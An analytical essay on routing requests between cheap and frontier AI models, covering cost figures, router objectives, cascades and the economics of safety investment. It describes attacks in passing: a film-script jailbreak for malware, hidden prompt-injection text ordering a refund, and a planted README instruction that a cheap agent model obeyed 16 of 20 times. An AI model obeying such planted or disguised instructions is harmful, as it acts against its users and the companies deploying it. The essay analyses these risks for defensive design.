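# Cheap and frontier AI models in routed systems: where safety effort matters

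## Model routing and the safety question it raises

Model routing means choosing which of several AI models will handle each request or each step of a task. Companies do this mainly to save money, because the most capable models cost many times as much as small ones and a lot of everyday work doesn't need them. But developers train and test models one at a time, while a routed system may answer with any of a dozen. The system's safety depends on which model gets each request, how bad it is when that model fails, and how much work went into making that model safe.

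### One company, two kinds of request

A company might use AI for two jobs, answering customers' support tickets and helping its engineers write code. The model behind each job is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. The company probably sends each request to a provider, which runs the model, returns an answer and charges by the token. A token is the unit in which models read and write text, and is about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens cover everything the company sends, including standing instructions and attached documents. Output tokens cover the answer and usually cost more.

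*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) estimates what a small business would pay to answer customer-support questions with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The business has 15,000 customers a month, and each asks three questions twice a week, which makes 360,000 questions. With about 1,800 tokens of input and 80 of output per question, the month costs about $21,200. For prompts this short, the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a small model on sale in 2026, lists a price of $0.10 for a million tokens of input and $0.50 for a million of output. At those prices, the same traffic costs about $79. Part of the gap comes from three years of falling prices, and part from the difference between the frontier tier (the most capable and most expensive models available at a given time) and the cheap tier (models that sell for a small fraction of frontier prices).

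Most tickets are about tracking a parcel or resetting a password, and a cheap model can handle them. The engineers' requests vary more in difficulty, from renaming a variable to finding a fault that runs through forty files. So the company uses a router, a program that picks a model for each request, usually by weighing predicted answer quality against price.

A system could also use a cascade, which sends the request to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one only if the answer fails a check. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) distinguish routers from cascades by timing, since a router in the narrow sense decides before any model has answered and a cascade decides afterwards. They add that working systems often combine the two, and that some cascades include safety checks on the request and the answer.

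### From FrugalGPT to the 2026 boom

FrugalGPT was an early cascade for language models. Chen and his co-authors compared twelve commercial models whose fees differed by up to a hundredfold, and trained a small scoring program to rate each answer's reliability from 0 to 1. In one test, the models had to tell from a news headline which way the gold price was moving. The cheapest of the cascade's three models answered first, and its answer was used if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise a second model answered, with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 answered if that score was also too low. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. The largest saving the paper reported was 98%. However, all three test tasks were narrow and had known right answers, which makes checking an answer much easier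 than it would be for a support ticket.

A year later, in *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built routers that choose between GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, a much cheaper open model, before either one answers. They trained the routers on people's votes between pairs of model answers, and gave some of them extra data. On MT Bench, a test of conversation, the best router kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while sending it only 14% of the requests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the best router had a different design and had to send GPT-4 54% of the requests to reach the same level. Routers trained only on the votes did about as well on MMLU as random routing, and improved when the researchers added about 1,500 exam questions to the training data. A router can therefore save much more on requests that resemble its training data than on other kinds.

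Routing reached the general public in August 2025 with GPT-5. OpenAI described the product as a fast model for most questions, a slower "reasoning" model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models went back to around 2018.

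In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* described as the fastest and cheapest model in its series. The change affected hundreds of millions of people and moved work towards the cheap model, even though it removed a router.

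Among businesses, the cost pressure came from agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking a step such as running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step until the task is finished. This uses far more tokens than answering one question, so the research firm Gartner expects that companies' AI won't get cheaper even as tokens do (Fortune, 2026). Spending so far supports this forecast. In *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, Rogelberg (2026) cited an index on which the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. She also cited the consultancy Bain's findings that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 and consumption grew by 450%, which together imply a bill 2.75 times as large.

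The company in Rogelberg's headline was Uber, which had used leaderboards to encourage its engineers to use AI as much as possible and ran through its 2026 budget in a few months. By August, its weekly agent requests had grown 9.4 times since February, while spending had stayed flat since April, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026). One reason was a router that sends smaller tasks to cheaper models. It is hard to say how much the router contributed, because Uber also capped the length of sessions, kept stored prompts available for longer and showed engineers what each session was costing. Its cost per thousand requests fell by nearly 34% on the same model, a drop that switching models cannot explain.

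On August 19, 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter gives developers a single connection to more than 400 models from more than 80 providers, by Stripe's count, and can choose among them for each request. OpenRouter (2026) reported traffic of over 10 trillion tokens a day, for more than 10 million developers and companies. Neither side published a price. Soni, Basil and Srivastava (2026), in *Payments firm Stripe to buy marketplace OpenRouter in AI push*, cited a source who put it slightly above $8 billion, while the New York Times reported $7.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stripe seals its OpenRouter deal for a reported $7.5bn or more*. Either figure is about six times OpenRouter's $1.3 billion valuation from months earlier. Stripe (2026) announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase. Mills (2026), in *Routing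 is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that Meta was working on a rival, and argued that routing makes models interchangeable and so could threaten frontier developers' profit margins. Those developers also fund much of the work on making models safe.

### What safety work consists of

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to act as its developer and users intend. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers can apply it to small models as well as large ones. For example, OpenAI wrote that it used its newest form of safety training on all the GPT-5 models, including a "nano" version.

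A guard model is a separate, usually small model that screens requests or answers for harm. The company in the example could place one in front of its router to check both support tickets and coding requests.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was safety-trained to refuse. For example, a customer might ask the support assistant for working malware and present the request as dialogue for a film script.

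An attacker can use prompt injection without conversing with the model. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a ticket attachment, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. For example, an attacker could write an instruction to issue a refund in white text on a white background.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chen and his co-authors recommended a version of it to save money, in which you collect an expensive model's answers to a few of your questions, train a cheap model on them, and then use the cheap model instead. If those answers are all about parcels and passwords, they contain few refusals.

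Safety effort covers all the work done to make a model's use safe: safety training, testing, guard models, monitoring, and responding to incidents.

### Four properties that come apart

People who worry about cheap models often have four properties in mind at once: low price, low capability, open weights (parameters that anyone can download, run or alter) and light safety training. These properties sometimes occur together, but for every pair, some model has one and lacks the other.

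An open-weight model can cost more than a closed one. Claude Haiku 5.5, whose weights are not public, is among the cheapest models on sale. GLM-5.2 has open weights under a permissive licence and costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, which is fourteen times Haiku's input price and nearly nine times its output price. GLM-5.2 is not an outlier, as the venture investor Tunguz compared prices in July 2026 and found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

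GLM-5.2 also shows that a model with open weights can be highly capable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that it ranked third among all available models on a widely used index of general ability when it came out. The gap between open and proprietary models was already small in the spring, when Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the index, reported scores of 54 for the best open models and 60 for the best proprietary one (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026).

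DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 isn't a frontier model, but it is much more capable than its price of $0.14 and $0.27 per million tokens would suggest. Willison (2026) thought it might be the best value of any model then available, and noted that it has 304 billion parameters but outranked a rival with 428 billion.

Haiku 5.5 again suggests that a model can be both cheap and less capable than others and still have had safety training. It is a small model, and Anthropic recommends its larger Opus 5.5 for complex coding. Yet the company reports extensive safety testing of Haiku 5.5 and published a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the previous Haiku indicates the range of such testing, which covered resistance to misuse, behaviour when working autonomously, cheating on tests, and help with dangerous weapons. These are a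 developer's accounts of its own product, and they show testing rather than training, but a company that had skipped the training would have little reason to publish the tests.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, which it released with open weights in August 2025, to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals out, so the copy a company runs may have lost some or all of the safety training the developer gave it.

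None of these examples rules out that cheap models are less safe on average. They do mean that a price list can't settle it.

### Three questions and three arguments

The question of whether safety effort goes to the right models is too vague to answer as it stands. It is easier to handle as three questions, each about something countable.

Two common measures of how much a company relies on each of its models can give opposite answers. A model's token share is its fraction of all the tokens processed, and its spend share is its fraction of all the money spent. Suppose the example company's frontier model costs fifty times as much per token as its cheap one and handles a tenth of the tokens. The frontier model then has a token share of 10% and a spend share of about 85%, so a reader of the usage log would conclude that the company relies mostly on the cheap model, while a reader of the invoice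 would conclude that it relies mostly on the frontier model.

Counting failures is a misleading way to compare the harm different models do, because the harms differ so much in size. A wrong answer about a refund costs a few dollars, while a coding agent that deletes a customer database may lose the company that customer. The most severe harms are those that only a very capable model could contribute to. OpenAI applied extra biological and chemical safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

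Outsiders can more easily count the published part of a model's safety effort than the spending on it. They can check which models have a system card, which tests it covers, and which safeguards the developer says it switched on. Budgets would be the natural measure, but a company-wide budget doesn't show how much went to each model.

Different answers to these questions lead to three positions on where safety effort should go. Under the volume argument, it should follow the number of requests, and so move to the cheap tier. Under the severity argument, it should follow the worst harm a model can cause, and so stay at the frontier. Under the system argument, it should go to the router and the guard models, because they process all the traffic whichever model answers.

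## How a router decides, and what its objective leaves out

The system argument puts safety effort in the router, so it matters what a router actually computes. In most published designs, it is a short sum. The router predicts how good each model's answer would be, subtracts the model's price times a fixed weight, and picks the model with the highest result:

score = predicted quality − w × price

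Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per request, the frontier model costs 20, and the company with the support tickets sets w at 0.01. For a password reset, the router predicts a quality of 0.97 from the cheap model and 0.98 from the frontier model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are 0.96 and 0.78, so the router chooses the cheap model. For the fault that runs through forty files, it predicts 0.40 and 0.85. The scores are 0.39 and 0.65, so it chooses the frontier model. With these numbers, the router chooses the frontier model only when its predicted quality is more than 0.19 higher, which is the price difference (19) multiplied by w (0.01).

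Papers arrange the terms of the router's objective differently. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) puts the weight on quality, while *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits it between quality and cost. If the weights are set to match, all three versions pick the same model.

In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) derive the formula from the problem of a company that wants to spend as little as possible while keeping its average answer quality above a target. The standard method for such problems (a Lagrangian) replaces the target with an exchange rate between quality and money. The router can then treat each request separately, and it should use the better model when the quality gained per extra dollar is high enough.

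This differs from the usual description of routing, in which each request goes to the cheapest model that is good enough. Elbakoury and his co-authors imagine two equally common kinds of request that cost the same to upgrade. The better model would raise quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first kind and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A router with a fixed minimum quality of 0.80 would upgrade only the first kind, gaining 0.01 instead of 0.19.

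The price in the formula can differ from the list price. In a conversation, a provider can store its processing of earlier turns and charge less to reuse it. Xue and colleagues cite a Claude Sonnet price of $3.00 per million input tokens, or $0.30 for tokens already stored. A rival model priced at $1.00 would have to process the whole conversation from scratch, so the same history would cost more. A router that accounts for this will tend to stay with the model that has been answering, so which model receives a harmful follow-up may depend on what the user asked earlier in the conversation.

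Routers learn to predict quality from examples. Ong and colleagues trained theirs to predict how likely the strong model is to beat the weak one on a given request, and the router chooses the strong model when that probability reaches a threshold. The training examples included about 65,000 comparisons judged by users of the website Chatbot Arena and about 120,000 judged by GPT-4. *CARROT* (2025) describes similar routers with a simpler training label, which counts the expensive model as the winner only if it is right and the cheap one is wrong.

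### Checking the answer afterwards

A cascade checks the cheap model's answer instead of predicting its quality. Suppose the cheap model can handle 80% of requests at the same prices. A router that sorts them perfectly costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 per request on average. A cascade runs the cheap model on every request and the frontier model on the 20% that fail the check, so it costs 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.

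| Setup | Average cost per request | Requests the cheap model sees | Requests the frontier model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 4.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Cascade | 5 | 100% | 20% |
| Frontier model only | 20 | 0% | 100% |

The router and the cascade cost almost the same, but in the cascade the cheap model receives every request, including every malicious one, and the frontier model receives only what the check rejects.

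In general, if the cheap model costs c, the frontier model costs C and the check accepts a share a of the cheap answers, a cascade costs c + (1 − a) × C. This is cheaper than using the frontier model alone as long as a is greater than c/C, which here is only 5%. The 80% is an assumption, but large shares do occur. In *Brick* (2026), which tested routers with three models, Qwen could solve 63% of the queries, so a router that always chose the more expensive Kimi overpaid on those.

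These calculations leave out the cost of the router and the check, and they overstate the savings from routing in other ways too. Elbakoury and colleagues warn that hard requests are often longer. If the hard fifth of the company's requests use ten times as many tokens each as the rest, the router saves 27% instead of 76%.

The router also has to identify which requests are easy. Elbakoury and his co-authors describe a cheap model that is right 90% of the time, a frontier model that is right 99% of the time, and a router that can't distinguish between requests. To reach 98% accuracy on average, the router must send 89% of the traffic to the frontier model. If the frontier model costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, this saves about a tenth of the cost of sending everything to the frontier model.

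A cascade likewise depends on how many bad answers its check accepts, and a strict check can still test for the wrong thing. If a model extracts data from an invoice, a program can confirm that the date is a date and the total is a number but miss a wrong account number. Chen and colleagues trained their scoring program on whether answers were correct, which is closer to what a user wants, but the program still measures only correctness.

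*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) lists other things a check could inspect, such as format, agreement between repeated answers, and compliance with a policy. A policy check could look for harm, but a check trained to recognise correct answers might make things worse. If the cheap model refuses to write malware, that check will probably give the refusal a low score, and the cascade will then pass the request to a more capable model.

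### Where harm could enter

Neither the router's score nor the cascade formula has a term for harm. The obvious repair is to add one:

score = predicted quality − w × price − v × expected harm

Here v sets how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unhelpful one. Only a few research routers have a term like this. Moslem and Kelleher found that most of the methods they surveyed combine error and cost into a single number. Such a number can't show whether a mistake only wasted money or saved money and gave the user a wrong answer. Chen and his co-authors left fairness and privacy to future work.

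Companies can also handle risk with fixed rules that override the router's score. Elbakoury and colleagues say that most production systems have rules that send certain kinds of request, such as medical or legal questions, to the strongest model whatever the router predicts, but they give no count to support this. Such a rule helps a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together. It protects less clearly against someone who wants to make a pathogen, because the strongest model could also help that person most if its safeguards failed.

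A target for average quality can hide failures concentrated in one type of request. Suppose the cheap model is right 99% of the time overall, and all its errors fall on one type of question about drug interactions. A router that sends everything to the cheap model would meet a 99% target but fail every patient who asks that type of question. Elbakoury and his co-authors give this example and suggest setting a separate minimum for each group of requests.

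Targets set as a percentage of the frontier model's quality sound stricter than they are. If the frontier model is right 99% of the time, keeping 95% of its quality allows accuracy to fall to about 94%, which means nearly six times as many errors.

### Whether compliance can count as quality

Safety could still affect the quality score if the people or programs that rate answers marked harmful ones down, but whether they do depends on the rating method. On an exam question with a known answer, a correct answer scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, even if the question is dangerous. On Chatbot Arena, the person who wrote the request votes, so somebody who asked for a phishing email will probably vote for the model that wrote it. GPT-4 as a judge might rate the refusal higher, depending on its instructions.

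A quality score can count a compliant answer to a harmful request as a success. Ong and colleagues also trained their routers on only the winner of each Chatbot Arena vote, without the answers themselves, so the routers could not distinguish a model that won by reasoning better from one that won because its rival refused.

This could push harmful requests towards the less safe model. Suppose the cheap model writes the phishing email and raters give it 0.80, while the frontier model refuses and gets 0.10. With the same prices and weight as before, the scores are 0.79 and −0.10. The router would learn to send such requests to the cheap model because it complies, and doing so would maximize the router's objective. Kassem and colleagues found routers that sent most jailbreak attempts to the weaker model, though their tests don't establish that the training labels were the reason.

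Better labels would help, but they wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the raters count a refusal as the right answer to a harmful request, and that the cheap model refuses 80% of the time and the frontier model 95%. The scores are 0.79 and 0.75, so the cheap model still gets the request, because the 15-percentage-point increase in refusals is worth less than the difference in price. If a harmful answer counts as three ordinary failures, the scores become 0.39 and 0.65, and the frontier model gets the request. Someone has to choose this weight, and a company that leaves it out has in effect set it to one.

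### A guarantee about wrong answers

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, Association for Computational Linguistics student research workshop, 2026) does offer a safety guarantee for routing. The guarantee limits how often the cheap model fails on the requests it receives.

In their method, a small program scores each request for how likely the cheap model is to handle it adequately. They then test cutoffs for that score on requests that the program hasn't seen and whose outcomes are known, and pick the lowest cutoff at which an upper bound on the failure rate is within the company's tolerance. They use an upper bound because the failure rate in a sample can be lower than the true rate by chance. For example, if 10 of 100 requests above some cutoff went wrong, the observed rate is 10%. But a true rate of 15% would produce 10 or fewer failures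 about one time in ten, so the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 15%.

With 90% confidence, the true failure rate among requests sent to the cheap model is no higher than the tolerance. This guarantee holds even if the scoring program is bad, though fewer requests will qualify. It does require future requests to resemble the ones in the sample.

Uddin and Bauer tested this with Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4, which cost 24.5 times as much per query. On school mathematics problems, with a tolerance of 30%, the conformal method sent 37% to Mixtral, had a failure rate of 28%, and saved 35% of the cost. The usual approach, which tunes the cutoff on a sample without a margin for sampling error, sent 60% to Mixtral and exceeded the tolerance, with a failure rate of 31.7%. On the MMLU exam questions, with a tolerance of 20%, the conformal method sent 90% to Mixtral and saved 87%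 of the cost.

Sending a request to the cheap model counts as "unsafe" here only if the cheap model would answer incorrectly and the expensive one correctly. If both would be wrong, it counts as safe. It also counts as safe if the cheap model would answer correctly, even if the answer is a recipe for a nerve agent.

The same mathematics could in principle bound the rate of harmful answers, if somebody relabelled the examples for harm. But a company could hardly tolerate harmful answers to 20% of requests. To show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 2,300 test requests with no harmful answers.

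The scoring program would also have to be much better. Uddin and Bauer calculate how good it must be from π, the share of requests that are safe to send to the cheap model, and α, the tolerance. The program must pass safe requests at least (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα) times as often as unsafe ones. If 99% of requests are safe and the tolerance is 0.1%, this ratio is about 10. Uddin and Bauer describe anything above 2 as typically infeasible for a program as simple as theirs.

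Attackers are a more basic problem. The guarantee holds only if future requests resemble past ones, but an attacker will keep trying new wordings and reuse whichever works.

### Routers that send nearly everything to the dearest model

All of this assumes that routers give most of the work to cheap models, but some give them very little. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers under a budget that determines which models a request may use. The router picks the one with the highest predicted score. As the budget rose, several routers came to send almost every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive of eleven models. A perfect router that knew every model's results in advance, and chose the cheaper model in a tie, would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of requests.

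An earlier version of the paper called this routing collapse and explained that many models are nearly tied on a given request, so small prediction errors change which one wins. Moslem and Kelleher's survey repeats this explanation. The current version still includes the ties but no longer treats them as the full explanation, because random errors should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. When Lai and his co-authors added random noise to the scores in a controlled test, the expensive model won about half the time. When they also gave a small bonus to models that are better in general, it won 79% of the time on the same test questions.

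Trained routers contained such a bonus. The researchers split each router's score into the model's average over all requests and a part specific to the request at hand. In one common type of router, the average alone selected the expensive model in 98.6% of the near-ties, while the specific part alone split the choice almost evenly. The router had mostly learned that GPT-4 is a good model. That preference was expensive because 95% of requests on this test had equally good answers available at different prices.

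A router that subtracts price from quality would pick the cheaper model in an exact tie, while one that only has to stay within a budget ignores price differences among the models it covers. Lai and colleagues trained a router to prefer the cheaper of two equally good models. It did better than the other routers, but matching GPT-4's quality on this test still cost 89% as much as using GPT-4 for everything.

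You can't tell how much work a company's cheap models do just from knowing that it has a router. The budget setting may matter more than the router. Companies might not need a router at all, since *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* found that always using the same tier often did about as well as four open-source routers. On one test, always using the strongest tier succeeded 80% of the time and beat all four.

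### Routing by phase in agents

Predicting difficulty works poorly for agents, because nearly every request from a coding agent looks hard. Khalil, who works on LiteLLM (software that connects applications to many models), describes an experimental router in *Subtask-Specific Routing*. It ignores difficulty and sorts the agent's recent actions into exploring (reading and searching files), implementing (changing files) and verifying (running tests). It sends exploring to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap open-weight model, implementing to Claude Opus 5, and verifying to the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

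Over twelve tasks, the DeepSeek model handled 73% of the agent's turns and cost $0.14, while Opus handled 14% and cost $2.56, or 82% of the bill. On the nine tasks that both this setup and an Opus-only agent solved, routing cut the cost by 46%, from $2.82 to $1.51, although the agent needed almost twice as many turns. Khalil presents this as the same quality for less money. But the sample is tiny, and a comparison limited to tasks that both setups solved can't show whether the router solves fewer.

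Mane (2026), a software engineer, divides the work in a similar way in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*. He runs agents on three tiers of models, including an open-weight model on a computer on his desk. He uses the frontier model for judgment and the cheaper ones for labour, and counts a step as judgment if nobody could write the test for a correct result beforehand. A rented open-weight model reads large codebases. His local model processes most of the tokens, while the paid models account for most of the spending.

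Routing by phase gives the cheap model most of the untrusted text. An agent's user may write only a few sentences, but the files, web pages and ticket attachments the agent takes in during the reading phase can come from anyone. Prompt injection works through this material, so the first model to process a planted instruction is usually the one the company chose for its low reading cost. Mane planted a harmless instruction in a README file, the introductory document of a software project, and his local model followed it 16 times out of 20.

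The cheap model may also be able to act on what it reads. Khalil's router chooses a model based on actions the agent has already taken, and it changes phase only after two consecutive actions of the new kind. If the cheap model, while exploring, reads a file that contains an instruction to change a setting, it could issue that command itself before the router switches to Opus. The phase rule doesn't estimate how risky an action is.

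How much of the planted text the frontier model sees depends on the design. In Khalil's setup, every request carries the full session history, so Opus also receives the planted text, but later. Mane recommends that the frontier model review just the change and its specification, because rereading everything would cancel the savings. That keeps the planted text away from the frontier model unless the cheap model copies it into its work. But the frontier model can then catch an attack only if it shows up in the change, and the change could look normal if the planted instruction was to send a password to an outside address.

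## Economic theory of where safety effort pays

Harm isn't a factor in how most routers choose a model, so preventing it falls to the people who train the models, screen the traffic and monitor the results. Their budgets are limited, and economics can help identify where the next dollar of safety effort would prevent the most harm and whether anyone has a reason to spend it there.

### Expected harm by tier

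The expected harm from a routed system is a sum over its tiers:

expected harm = sum over tiers of (requests × failure rate × severity)

A failure is an answer or action that does harm, and severity is the average harm per failure. Suppose a system sends 800 requests to a cheap model that fails 2% of the time and 200 to a frontier model that fails 0.5% of the time. The cheap model then fails 16 times and the frontier model once.

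Suppose also that a certain amount of effort would cut either model's failure rate by a tenth. That effort would prevent 1.6 failures if applied to the cheap model and 0.1 if applied to the frontier model. It therefore does more good on the frontier model only if a failure there is more than 16 times as severe as a failure of the cheap model.

The threshold is 16 because the cheap model gets four times as many requests and fails four times as often. Routing explains only the difference in requests. If the two models failed equally often, the threshold would be 4, so much of the case for the cheap tier in this example depends on a difference in failure rates that only testing can establish.

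Effort may not cut both models' failure rates by the same proportion. A more capable model might learn a rule from fewer examples, and if the same effort cut its failure rate by 30% instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to about 5. But the frontier model may already have had most of the easy improvements. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of diminishing returns by making the chance of an accident proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the amount of safety-training data and β describes how easily the model learns from it. With β at 1, doubling the data halves the chance of an accident. If the frontier model has already had ten times as much safety data as the cheap one, the percentage reduction in its failure rate from another thousand examples is only about a tenth of the cheap model's, and the threshold rises to 160.

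| Assumption | How many times as severe a frontier failure must be |
|---|---|
| Effort cuts both failure rates by the same proportion | 16 |
| The same, but both models fail equally often | 4 |
| Effort cuts the frontier rate by three times as much | 5.3 |
| The frontier model has had ten times as much effort, with diminishing returns | 160 |

Diminishing returns also mean the cheap tier shouldn't get all the safety data. Suppose both models start with equal amounts, all failures are equally bad, and β is 1. If the cheap model has 16 failures and the frontier model has 1, the best split of the same total data is four to one in the cheap model's favor, the ratio of the square roots of their failure counts. The cheap model's failures then fall to 10 and the frontier model's rise to 2.5, for a total of 12.5 instead of 17.

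The result of this calculation is much less stable when failures can be catastrophic. Suppose an ordinary failure does 1 unit of harm in either tier, but one frontier failure in a million leads to a disaster that does 100 million units. The average frontier failure then does 101 units of harm, well above the threshold of 16. If the true rate is one in ten million, the average is 11 units, and the effort belongs in the cheap tier. The choice of tier therefore depends on a rate too low for any company to measure by counting incidents.

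It helps to calculate the sum separately for each type of harm, because training a model not to invent refund policies does little to stop it from helping with a pathogen. If the cheap model isn't capable enough to help with the pathogen, it adds nothing to the sum for that harm, however many requests it handles. But a low price doesn't guarantee that the model lacks that capability.

The figures of 800 and 200 also describe ordinary users, whom the router assigns to a model. But someone who wants a weapon will look for the most compliant model that is capable enough.

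### The sum, the weakest part and the strongest part

Adding up failures works when each request succeeds or fails on its own. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other cases, in which a group's protection depends on its weakest or its strongest member. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian applied all three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' combined work. If the wall's height varies, its protection may depend on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

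The company's support tickets are close to the sum case, because customers don't choose the model, most of them mean no harm, and a wrong refund from one model doesn't make another model's answers worse.

A routed system is more like the uneven wall when an attacker can choose which model to attack. On a marketplace such as OpenRouter, a user can name the model. In a cascade, an attacker who fools the cheap model and gets past the answer check never meets the frontier model. In Khalil's coding agent, a planted instruction may need to take over only the model that reads the files, even if Opus would have resisted it. More safety training for the frontier model does nothing against these attacks while the cheap model is easier to fool.

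A guard model that reads every request and answer, and can block either, comes closest to the best-shot case, in which safety depends on the strongest defence. But it can block only attacks that appear in what it reads. A frontier model that reviews only the finished code cannot stop an agent from sending a password to an outside address before the review.

Most guards fall somewhere between these cases. If the model gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests and the guard misses 10% of those answers, harmful answers get through on 0.2% of requests, provided the two fail independently. That assumption may not hold against an attacker, who will look for wordings that make both fail.

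Varian mainly studied who does the work when several parties share a system. In his model, each party benefits if the system works, pays for its own effort, and decides alone how much effort to make. Suppose the probability of failure is 1/(1 + x), where x is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs $1,000. A failure would cost the deploying company $100,000 and the router operator $25,000. Acting alone, the company would put in 9 units, making the probability of failure 10%, and the operator would put in 4, making it 20%.

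If safety depends on the total effort, the company puts in all 9 units and the operator puts in none. If it depends on whichever party puts in less, the company has no reason to exceed the operator's 4 units, so the system fails 20% of the time, even though the company would be willing to put in enough effort to lower that to 10%. If they agreed to put in about 7 units each, they could lower the failure rate to about 13%.

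When parties' costs differ, Varian finds that adding more parties makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest part. The second case is a concern for a marketplace with hundreds of models, since each new model may come from a developer who put very little effort into safety.

He also adds an attacker to the model. If the defender's costs are smaller relative to its potential loss than the attacker's costs are relative to its potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If they are larger, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker carries on anyway. Cheap tokens probably help the attacker, because trying another thousand wordings costs very little.

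### Frontier developers

A frontier developer has strong reasons to avoid public failures, since its name is on the model and its large customers can leave. It also charges enough per token to pay for a lot of prevention. But it doesn't bear the full cost of an accident. If it bore a tenth of the cost and chose its effort by Tsoy's formula with β at 1, it would spend about 32% of what it would if it bore the full cost, and accidents would be about three times as common. The gap is likely to be largest for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

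Competition can widen the gap. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom in which one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. Its rivals then expect to finish lower in the race, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. In the worst case, the cuts continue until winning is barely worth it, even counting the gains in reputation.

Much of the formal literature is about this race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the prize for beating rivals, and the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else. It also summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies advance while sharing the risk of one disaster. They can go on racing forever only when the risk is low, and hiding their capabilities from each other makes it harder for them to hold back. In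 a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed.

Safety also competes with performance for the same computers and researchers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power could make AI more or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power grows. It also finds that, under many assumptions, a government should subsidize the less safety-conscious developer. The more careful developer won't give up as much safety to compete on performance, so a subsidy would change its behaviour less. If that carries over to routed systems, a dollar of outside money might improve safety more at the less careful developer, whichever tier it sells in.

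These models assume that companies value safety mainly for its effect on their own returns, an assumption that is easy to overstate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, a bank will pay more for a coding agent that doesn't delete its records.

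Routing could weaken this incentive even if developers aren't racing each other. In Tsoy's model, a developer invests in safety because safer models let it charge higher fees, and it generally invests more when it has more bargaining power. A router that makes models interchangeable, as Mills argued it would, reduces that power. Tsoy's main model has only one developer, so this is an extrapolation, but I expect routing to weaken the incentive to invest in any safety feature that buyers can't see.

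### Developers of cheap models

The developer of a cheap model can spend less on safety per token. Open-weight models face particular price pressure because several hosts can sell the same model. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) recorded 732 price changes on the marketplace in 90 days, 97% of them on open-weight models. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of closed models.

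Safety screening is harder to afford on a thin margin. *Llama Guard 3 8B API Pricing* lists a small guard model made by Meta at $0.02 per million input tokens. Screening all of a model's text at that rate would add 15% to the price of a model that costs $0.13 per million tokens, but only 3% to the price of one that costs $0.70. The seller of the cheaper model therefore has a much stronger reason to leave the guard out, even though it does the same work for both.

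The result depends heavily on what the guard costs. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page lists the same guard at $0.484 per million input tokens, which is more than the cheap model costs. *What Is Jev?* (Karo, 2026) gives a price of $0.042 for Jev, a model that returns decisions instead of text and could in principle do similar screening.

| Guard price per million input tokens | Added to a $0.13 price | Added to a $0.70 price |
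|---|---|---|
| $0.02 (Llama Guard, cheapest listing) | 15% | 3% |
| $0.042 (Jev) | 32% | 6% |
| $0.484 (Llama Guard at Cloudflare) | 372% | 69% |

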